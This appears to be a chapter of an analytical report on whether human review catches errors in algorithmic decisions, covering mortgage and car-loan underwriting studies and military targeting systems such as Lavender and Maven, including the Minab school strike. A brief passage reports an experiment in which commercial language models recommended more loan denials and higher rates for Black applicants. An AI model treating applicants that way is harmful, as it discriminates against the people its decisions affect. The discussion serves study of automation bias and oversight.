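A lender may first send offers only to people on a purchased list whose credit scores exceed some minimum. People who inquire on their own go through a prescreen, which for a US mortgage is a quick look at their credit score and the income and savings they report. Lenders may talk people with low scores out of going further, and people who give up at this stage do not appear in any count of refusals. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared credit checks with formal applications and found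 far fewer applications per check among people with low scores.

Applicants hand over pay slips, tax returns and bank statements, and the lender enters the details into automated underwriting software. The most common program belongs to Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders. The program considers factors such as the applicant's credit history, debts, savings and deposit, but not race or neighbourhood, and recommends whether to approve the loan. An underwriter in a separate department, not the loan officer who helped with the application, makes the final decision after verifying the documents and applying any stricter rules the lender has added, known as overlays.

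Car lenders make many more decisions without human review. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes a process in which software approves applicants with clean records and modest debts, rejects those with plainly bad records, and refers the rest to an analyst. It also refers files with inconsistent data, such as a Social Security number that does not match the address. Lenders automate the clear cases partly for speed, because car dealers can send the same application to several lenders and a slow answer may lose the customer.

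Between 2018 and 2022, Capital One, Ford Credit and five other lenders automated almost all the car loans in Khoei's data. Nissan's finance arm still used analysts for more than half of its loans, and Fifth Third Bank used them for all. The shares hardly changed over those years, even during the pandemic, though they may well have changed since. They also cover only loans that lenders made and then packaged for investors, so they do not show how many applicants the software rejected. Someone it rejects may receive the notice of reasons that US law requires although nobody at the lender has read the application. (In its SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court accepted that producing a score can itself count as the decision.)

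### When mortgage lenders depart from the software

Bhutta and colleagues had both the software's recommendation and the lender's decision for nearly 9 million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. The software approved about 94% of the applications. Lenders denied about 7% of those and about 60% of the ones it had not approved. The final decision therefore differed from the recommendation in about 9% of cases, and the software had approved roughly two-thirds of the applications that lenders denied.

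Reversing the software in 9% of cases is a lot of influence for a late stage, but only some of it comes from the underwriter's own judgement. An underwriter may turn down a loan because of new information, such as the house being worth less than the applicant expected. The underwriter may also be applying a rule the lender chose during set-up, such as an overlay that requires a higher credit score than the software does. In other cases the underwriter may use their own judgement, for instance by accepting an explanation for an old missed payment. The data do not separate these reasons, so individual judgement reversed the software in at most 9% of cases and probably in far fewer.

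Lenders' departures from the software's recommendations added little to the overall racial gap in denials. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap of 9.1 percentage points before rounding. If they had followed every recommendation, the gap would still have been 8.5 points, although the software did not use race. Lenders were more likely to deny Black applicants than White applicants when the software had recommended approval, and less likely to approve them when it had not. Among applicants with the same recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points, and among those who also had similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans, it was 2.0.

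Even the remaining 2-point gap may overstate unequal treatment by lenders, because Bhutta and colleagues could not see everything that lenders saw, such as an applicant's cash reserves. They found larger unexplained gaps at lenders who were strict with White applicants and almost none at the most lenient lenders. We would expect this pattern if strict lenders were reacting to risks missing from the data. Lenders that automated more of the process had, if anything, larger gaps.

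This reasoning assumes the paperwork is reliable, though. Lenders often blamed the unexplained denials on incomplete applications or details they could not verify, and Black borrowers were far more likely to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork. An applicant who gets less help with the forms can end up with a worse file, and comparing files will then not reveal the unequal treatment.

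### Letting lenders adjust the recommendation

Costello, Down and Mehta's *Machine + Man* (2019) tested overrides by making them easier for some lenders and not for others. The lenders were suppliers offering trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. Credit2B, a company that used a neural network to recommend a credit limit for each customer, gave a random half of 428 suppliers a slider to raise or lower the limit in November 2018. It told them to use the slider for "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommended figure, though many of them could already depart from it within set bounds or with a manager's approval.

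Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommendation by 18% more than the others did. They did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's. (A default here meant that a bill went overdue, which is much milder than a borrower who never pays.)

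The improvement came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts, which the model had little information about. For public companies and private firms that used social media, the model did just as well without the extra discretion. The suppliers with the slider did worse on customers that many suppliers were competing for. They may have accepted late payers to win business, since they also had a 68% larger increase in orders, but the sales data were too coarse to link those orders to the risky customers.

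Costello and colleagues assigned the slider at random, so their experiment is good evidence that discretion can help. It is weaker evidence about banks, because an underwriter usually has only a file, whereas a supplier may visit a customer's premises and see its orders fall before any credit bureau learns of trouble. The experiment was also short, and the researchers had not registered in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare.

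### Taking the decision away from people

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied a major US car lender that randomly assigned each application either to software that decided alone or to a human underwriter who had only the file. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, a reduction of 6.8%. Their interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher, so some of the lender's gain came from borrowers paying more.

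The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that human underwriters performed about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex.

Part of the reason was that the underwriters had an incentive to win loans from competing lenders. To limit risk, their own lender required an exception and a higher interest rate when a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters used this threshold to win business by offering better terms to risky borrowers whose loans fell just below it. In that range, they charged less than the software did for similar loans, and the software's loans had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years.

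This experiment compares software with people, so it doesn't directly show what a reviewer adds to software. It does suggest that a reviewer may add little when they work from the same file as the software and have a target to meet.

Automated lending decisions can become less reliable when conditions change faster than the software's data. At the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, the chance of an automated decision jumped at certain credit scores, so Khoei compared borrowers just above and below those scores. Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. Afterwards, automated loans were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years than loans decided by people.

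That estimate looks too large to take literally, since only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years. It applies only to the few borrowers whose score determined whether an analyst saw them. The direction of the effect is more credible, because fully automated lenders also did worse after the pandemic began than lenders that used both automation and analysts. Analysts approved smaller, shorter loans, perhaps because they could read about layoffs in the news and act on them before anyone had retrained the model.

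### Overruling a refusal

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers often overrule its AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. The company had let the AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Then a regulatory cap on interest rates made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, the AI rejected more applicants than the company wanted, and the company brought loan officers back. They meet each applicant for about half an hour before deciding.

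The officers lent larger sums for longer and at lower interest rates than the AI recommended. Chen and colleagues estimate that these changes raised profit on 52% of loans but lowered average profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because a few loans went very badly. For loans the AI had recommended refusing, the comparison uses the amount and interest rate it proposed in case the company lent anyway. The estimate therefore reflects the officers' choice of loan terms more than their decisions to lend, and it excludes applicants they turned down.

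The officers added more value when their notes contained facts the AI lacked, such as a son's offer to share his father's payments. They added less when they knew the borrower personally, were behind their colleagues on approvals, or were deciding in the half-hour before dinner. Case complexity and officer tiredness together explained more of the variation in added value than the facts the AI lacked.

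Loan officers can sometimes spot an algorithm's mistake without outside facts. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which only some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree much more often, but they chose better cases in which to disagree because they could tell when the factors contradicted one another. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

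In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a related result from an Asian microloan company. Evaluators made the best decisions, and showed less gender bias, when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. The analysts at Khoei's car lenders do not get a full explanation of the software's recommendations. This may protect them from anchoring on those recommendations, but it also hides the contradictions that helped the microloan evaluators.

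Overrides thus seem to improve lending when the officer knows a relevant fact that the model lacks, or can see that the model's reasons do not fit the case. Otherwise, they mostly change who gets a loan and do little for repayment. They do harm when the officer is trying to meet a target or help a friend. Evidence that overrides add racial bias is weaker than many people would expect, at least for US mortgages, which regulators watch unusually closely.

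### Moving the cut-off

A lender that overrides most of its software's refusals could lower the cut-off instead. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply for a loan, with 100 people at each score from 601 to 700, and the software recommends approving everyone who scores 651 or more. Officers review the 2,000 people who score from 641 to 660 and override a tenth of the recommendations, turning 100 refusals into approvals and 100 approvals into refusals. If the lender employed no officers and lowered the cut-off by two points, it would also change 200 outcomes.

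When applicants are spread evenly like this, officers' overrides are equivalent to moving the cut-off by the share of cases they override multiplied by the width of the band they review, which here is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. To match a ten-point move, which a manager can make in an afternoon, officers would have to override half the cases they review.

The effect of overrides on repayment depends on whether officers know anything about applicants beyond their scores. Suppose 90% of applicants in a score band would repay. If officers know only the score, the applicants they refuse and those they approve instead are equally likely to repay. If officers have private information, they might refuse 100 applicants of whom 80 would repay and approve 100 others of whom 95 would.

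| Change | Outcomes changed | Change in loans made | Change in defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off falls by two points | 200 | +200 | +20 |
| Officers override without extra information | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Officers override with private information | 200 | 0 | −15 |

Officers can improve the selection of borrowers without lending more, which a change in the cut-off cannot do. But the second row can hide serious bias. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people just above the cut-off belong to one ethnic group, and the officers' 100 refusals all go to members of that group. Half of the group's members in that band would be refused loans, but the lender's total lending and defaults would stay the same, so a bank that judged its officers only by repayment would not notice the bias.

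Lending rules written into software have affected whole markets. In *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2024) studied the first automated mortgage systems, which differed enough for them to separate the effect of automation from that of new lending standards. Freddie Mac's system, Loan Prospector, increased the share of loans that were large relative to the borrower's income by around 30%. The places where lenders first adopted it had an early housing boom, which Johnson and Tzur-Ilan attribute to the system's underwriting rules.

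### What the score leaves out

Moving the cut-off does not help a lender that cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used US credit scores predict default less accurately for groups that lenders have historically under-served, mainly because these groups have thin credit files, which record few past loans. The way the model fits the data matters much less, so retraining it on the same files would not help much.

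To measure accuracy, the researchers had to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. According to Stanford's institute for AI research, HAI, they had credit data on 50 million people and looked at how rejected mortgage applicants kept up with other debts, such as car loans. This assumes that someone who pays a car loan on time would also pay a mortgage on time, which seems reasonable but is not certain.

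A second illustrative example shows how noise can keep people from getting credit even when nobody is prejudiced. There are two groups of 100 applicants. In each group, 50 people have a 95% chance of repaying and 50 have a 75% chance, and the lender requires at least 90%. The first group has long credit histories, so the software can identify and approve the 50 safer borrowers, two or three of whom default. The second group has little credit history, so the software gives everyone the group's average repayment chance of 85% and approves nobody.

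Now suppose a perfectly fair officer reviews the second group. She has the same files, so she also sees 100 people with an 85% chance of repaying. She can approve 50 at random, which makes the approval rates equal. But seven or eight of those 50 will default, about three times as many as in the first group, and half of the safest applicants will still go without a loan. She has removed the gap in approvals without finding out who deserved one. (Noise can also work in applicants' favour. If the lender required only 80%, it would approve the whole second group.)

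Better information would help a loan officer far more than greater authority. For example, Fannie Mae's software did not consider rent payments in 2018 and 2019 but later began to, which gives people who have never borrowed a way to show that they pay on time. An officer can also collect data herself by asking questions, as the Chinese lender's officers do. If she has the power to approve loans but no time to ask questions, she still has only the same 100 files to work from.

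Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that the 2-point gap in mortgage denials also leaves out the harm from noise in the scores. They compared people with similar recorded scores, whether or not those scores were equally accurate. A lender could treat applicants with the same score alike, show no gap on this measure, and still refuse many people in one group who would have repaid.

### Language models as underwriters

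Large language models can add a more direct kind of bias. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) describes a Lehigh University experiment in which leading commercial models evaluating loan applications consistently recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants. Fannie Mae's software gives two such applicants the same answer because it does not use their race.

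The models in that experiment are more than two years old, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment also measured recommendations rather than actual loans. But if a lender used such a model, an officer who saw one file at a time could not detect the bias, just as Herbert, the executive in Kozlovski's hiring example, could not. The lender could find the bias before using the model by submitting each test application twice, changing only the applicant's race.

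## Whether final approval catches earlier errors in military targeting

Outsiders cannot calculate what share of early errors final approval catches, because armed forces rarely publish how many proposed targets their reviewers reject or how many approved targets turn out to be civilian. Armed forces also have no equivalent of a lender's repayment records to reveal their mistakes. The available evidence consists of leaks, reconstructions of particular strikes, laboratory experiments and one comparison of strikes before and after an AI system was introduced. It overrepresents failures, because the news does not report when a reviewer removes a school from a target list.

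### What the software does at each stage

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, it combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified the unit best placed to hit each target. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven also used Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. Palantir's technology chief said in October that the Pentagon had replaced Claude, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar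 says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

Israel has used several targeting systems in Gaza. The Gospel proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender proposes people. Another system, Where's Daddy?, tracks people already on the target list and alerts officers when those people enter their family homes. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

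| Stage | Maven Smart System | Israeli systems, as the officers described them |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | People choose the data sources and the rules for strikes | People choose Lavender's training data and threshold, and how many civilian deaths to accept |
| Search | Software detects objects in images and gathers intelligence about them | Lavender goes through data on most of Gaza's residents; the Gospel looks for buildings |
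| Ranking | Software helps staff set priorities | Lavender scores each person from 1 to 100 |
| Recommendation | Software suggests targets, units and munitions | Lavender proposes people and the Gospel proposes buildings |
| Execution | People order and carry out the strike | People order and carry out the strike, often after an alert from Where's Daddy? |

Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). "Supported" could mean anything from displaying a map to proposing the target, so the software may have played different roles in different strikes.

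The systems also give reviewers more cases. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said an AI system produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where staff had previously found about 50 a year.

### Twenty seconds for each name

According to the officers Abraham interviewed, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct, and approved the list for wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

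The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. No outsider has inspected Lavender, so the figures depend on the officers' accounts. The military and the officers disagree about what the software does, but their accounts of the review may conflict less, because an army can require an independent examination and its officers can still spend only 20 seconds on it.

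If the reported figures are right, reviewing the whole list took about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Spending five more minutes on each name would have added about 385 shifts, which 50 officers could have worked in eight days. The army could therefore have reviewed the list more slowly if it had accepted a delay.

Doing the same check more slowly would have achieved little, however. Suppose 100 names in 1,000 are wrong and five of those belong to women. Confirming that each target is a man removes the five and leaves 95 wrong names among 995, so the share of errors falls from 10% to 9.5%. To catch the rest, the officer would need to look at evidence about what each man does.

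The one-in-ten error rate also applies only to people on the list. Gaza had about 2.2 million residents, so 3,700 wrongly listed people would be about 0.2% of those who were not militants. A developer could truthfully report that the software correctly left more than 99% of civilians off the list, even though one in ten approved names was a mistake.

Some errors arose after approval. The officers said that hours could pass between an alert from Where's Daddy? and the bombing, and that a man sometimes left in the meantime, so the bomb killed his family but not him. Compiling the list more carefully would not have prevented this, but checking the house just before the attack might have. This is good evidence for safeguards at the point when a strike is carried out. But the families were in danger because commanders had decided to attack men at home and, according to the officers, to accept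 up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but The New York Times (2026) reported that in March a preliminary military inquiry found that an American targeting mistake had caused the strike.

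The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the school and the base. The school gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The error began when the US target data was not updated to reflect these changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the Pentagon develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the entry to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates.

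An analyst had already recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In terms of the decision chain, the search had found the correct information about the building, but the set-up kept it from reaching the people choosing targets.

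Staff had another chance to catch the error when they developed the target. Their software contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials repeatedly bypassed these warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike.

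US doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally check targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of old and new satellite images, but nobody has established whether they did so for Minab.

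Reports conflict about Maven's role. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a list compiled by people over decades, and officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets. These accounts could all be true if Maven selected an existing entry from the database and proposed it for the opening attack. Its recommendation would then have repeated the old label without adding evidence that the label was correct.

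Who gave the final approval, and how long they had, is not public. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That opinion fits US doctrine, which leaves the decision to commanders.

The last stage seems to have worked as designed. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people give it, and those who launch it can see no more of the building than Ekelhof's F-16 pilot could see of the compound. The school was on a US target list, according to people familiar with the strike quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), so a more accurate missile would not have prevented the error.

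### Human error, old data or reliance on AI

The explanation for the strike has changed as more officials have talked. In March, The New York Times' sources thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and suspected ordinary human error. Albergotti's sources similarly blamed the people who compile target lists for missing the signs of a school or failing to record them.

In September, Bloomberg reported findings from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review of the strike. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the officials listed old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as causes, though the headline names only AI. Reportedly, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying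 data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

| Explanation | Main evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Analysts and reviewers missed public signs of a school | Whether reviewers had recent images in front of them |
| Old data | The 2019 note never reached the target database | Why officials bypassed warnings that the data were old |
| Reliance on AI | Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence | Whether they would have checked by hand without Maven |
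| Haste and staff cuts | US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | Whether a larger staff would have examined this site |

These explanations are more compatible than they seem, because each concerns a different missed opportunity. A correct database entry, a link to the analyst's note, a heeded warning or proper vetting would each probably have saved the school.

Similar mistakes happened before Maven. In 1999 the CIA used old maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, but the building was the Chinese embassy, and American aircraft bombed it, killing three people. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two strikes in Afghanistan after 1999, one of which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility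 in 2015.

The history shows that an army can bomb the wrong building without AI, but not whether Maven made a difference at Minab. To know that, an investigator would have to find out whether the staff who trusted Maven to flag old data had stopped checking for it themselves. If they had, introducing the software removed a safeguard, even though the software itself made no error.

The Pentagon's review may contain the answer. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress called for its release in July. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cited an October Bloomberg report that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to hold the review until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for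 months. It was still unpublished on 23 October, when EconoTimes reported Petraeus's remarks. Until it is released, almost everything reported about the causes comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have reason to blame another office or a machine.

### What the approver could have known

A commander who opened the Minab entry would have seen a building labeled as military on the same block as a real naval base, so rereading the entry would only have confirmed the label.

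Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 entries in a targeting database are out of date. Three reviewers who compare the strike plan with the database will catch none of the 20, because the plan matches the database. One reviewer who looks at recent images and recognises 80% of the changed sites will catch 16. An approval adds an independent check only if the approver has evidence that could contradict the database.

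Whether an approver catches an error depends more on the information they see than on the time they have. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though that is not how long each approval took, because many people worked at once and planners had prepared much of the list beforehand. An approver who saw only the database entry would not have recognized the school even in an hour, but 86 seconds might well be enough with the right image. A 2018 satellite image already showed the school's painted walls and soccer pitch, and Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses.

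Time also became short only late in the process. The building had stood in the same place for years, and the changes were complete by about 2017. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to check a fixed site against recent images, checking 1,000 sites takes 333 hours, or one day's work for 42 analysts. A headquarters could find that many analysts more easily before a war than on the first morning of the war.

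The approver could still have caught the error if CNN's sources are right about the warnings. An approver who cannot tell whether a building is a school can still see in a few seconds, without new intelligence, that nobody has checked the entry for years, and can refuse to approve it until someone does.

The disruption from such a rule would depend on how many entries carried warnings, which nobody has reported. If there were 20, commanders could have postponed those strikes with little effect on the campaign, but refusing 600 would have meant giving up most of the opening attack, and an officer would have needed unusual authority to insist on it. Without that number, it is hard to say whether the approver neglected an easy check or had no power in practice to make it.

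A civilian-harm team would have checked the target without depending on its label, by mapping schools and hospitals first and only then comparing them with the target list. A Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for staff to map the presence of civilians before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to the findings that Erfan relays. Such an official would have had a much better chance of noticing this school, though one person, or even ten, might still have missed it among a thousand targets.

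### When the approver has evidence of their own

Independent evidence does not always help an approver catch errors, because the approver may abandon it. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a quick series of images, each marked by a symbol as an enemy or not. They then saw one image again without its symbol, and had to recall whether it was an enemy and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their minds.

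Across two experiments with more than 500 people, participants reversed their decisions in most cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from chance.

The participants still gave up correct answers after committing to them before they heard the advice. But they had seen each image for less than a second, so it was reasonable to be unsure and defer to an adviser that might have seen more. They had no way of knowing that the robot was guessing. An officer with clear live video might stick more firmly to their own judgment. The experiment also involved no real deaths and no superior who wanted more targets.

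In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most likely to defer. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's stated competence also affected people's answers.

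If the same curve applies to officers, a short introduction to AI could make some of them worse reviewers by replacing their suspicion with slight overconfidence. The experiment does not show this, because it compared members of the public with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Still, armed forces that rely on brief training as a safeguard should test whether trained officers catch more planted errors.

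### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

AI can also send the approver targets that people would have missed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, describes a case from the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat is telling the truth, better detection produced a false positive that would otherwise never have reached the commander, and the commander did not catch the error.

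One such case does not show what usually happens, so Shabibi also compared US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. Airwars counts strikes that the US military has announced or that other sources attribute to it, and records the minimum number of civilians reported killed. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

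| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19 additional deaths. With so few strikes, the change in the last row, from about 14% to a little over 20%, could have arisen by chance.

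The comparison also does not isolate Maven's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command could also now approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each, even without Maven.

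Shabibi writes that it would be "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The main conclusion of the analysis is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is fair, but the same data cannot show that Maven failed to reduce harm, because the loosened rules might have led to even more deaths without the software.

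A better study would compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Failing that, it could compare Somalia with a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven was not yet in use. Both comparisons require records of when officers used the software. In a case from February 2024, a US military spokesperson told Airwars that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If that is true, even the military lacks the records needed for either comparison.

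Early versions of Maven recognised objects poorly in difficult conditions. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old and have little bearing on Minab, where the building was easy to see and the mistake was in its label.

### Using AI to check a target

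The case for more AI in targeting is strongest for mistakes like this one, in which people failed to compare a database entry with public information. Software can make that comparison for thousands of entries overnight. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images, or just an internet search, could have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts want software to automatically compare entries with services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person for review.

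Suppose that software examines the list of 1,000 targets with 20 outdated entries, and flags 80% of the outdated entries and 5% of the current ones. Analysts then have 65 sites to investigate (16 + 49) instead of 1,000. At half an hour each, this takes about 33 hours instead of 500, and it catches 16 of the 20 errors if the analysts judge the flagged sites correctly. A person remains responsible for each decision to remove a target, and false alarms only take up some time. Automation bias is also less harmful here, because an analyst who believes a false alarm delays an attack instead of approving one.

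According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's September reporting, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before it authorises strikes. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published figures on how many outdated entries the new checks catch.

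A checking tool can still make reviewers less careful about whatever it does not flag. In the example, four outdated entries remain among 935 unflagged ones, so the chance that an unflagged target is wrong falls from 2% to about 0.4%, and some relaxation is justified. But if the software does not check the age of the data, the chance is still 2%, and a reviewer who is reassured by the lack of a flag is mistaken. Some of the staff at Central Command seem to have made that mistake in February. Before relying on the new version, the command could test both the software and its officers with planted outdated entries.

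Flags are also useful only if someone has time to investigate them. One analyst would need four days to check the 65 flagged sites in the example. With only one day before the attack, 49 would go unexamined, and a commander would have to either postpone those strikes or approve them with the warnings still in place. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up its work on civilian harm while cutting the staff who did it.

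Even correctly flagging an error may not fix it permanently. Maven cannot change the authoritative intelligence database by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's summary. An analyst who takes a school off the current target list therefore also has to make sure somebody corrects the database entry, or the building may reappear as a military target in the next plan.

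## Who should answer when influence and authority come apart

An analyst has more responsibility than power if they can take a school off one target list but cannot correct the database behind it. If a missile later hits the school, an inquiry may still start with that analyst. Loan officers and recruiters can be in the same position, and much more law applies to them.

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a nurse's mortgage because someone typed her income as $52,000 a year instead of $82,000. The underwriter must review 240 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes for each. Checking her pay slips would reveal the mistake but take ten minutes, so he accepts the recommendation, and the nurse loses the house she was about to buy. A manager set the quota, and an outside vendor wrote the software. Who should answer to the nurse?

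### When nobody seems to be at fault

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to hold responsible for some of the harm machines cause. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept that it cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for some of their actions.

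Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The more a weapon makes its own choices, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it out. Blaming the weapon is pointless because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow held that someone must be responsible for deaths in a just war, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

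Neither argument fits the nurse's case well. Anyone at the bank could have predicted that some incomes would be wrong and that two minutes would not be enough to catch the errors. The manager knew the quota and could have changed it.

Suppose instead that the software had learned from old loans to penalise people who apply at three in the morning, as nurses on night shifts might. Nobody chose that rule or knew about it, so this case is closer to what Matthias had in mind. But the bank did choose software whose behaviour it could not fully predict. Someone who keeps a tiger cannot predict whom it will bite, and still has to pay for the injury. That is a good reason to make the bank compensate the nurse, but a weaker reason to blame anyone there if the bank had tested the software carefully and found nothing wrong, so a responsibility gap remains, though it is narrower than it first appears.

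### When the nearest person takes the blame

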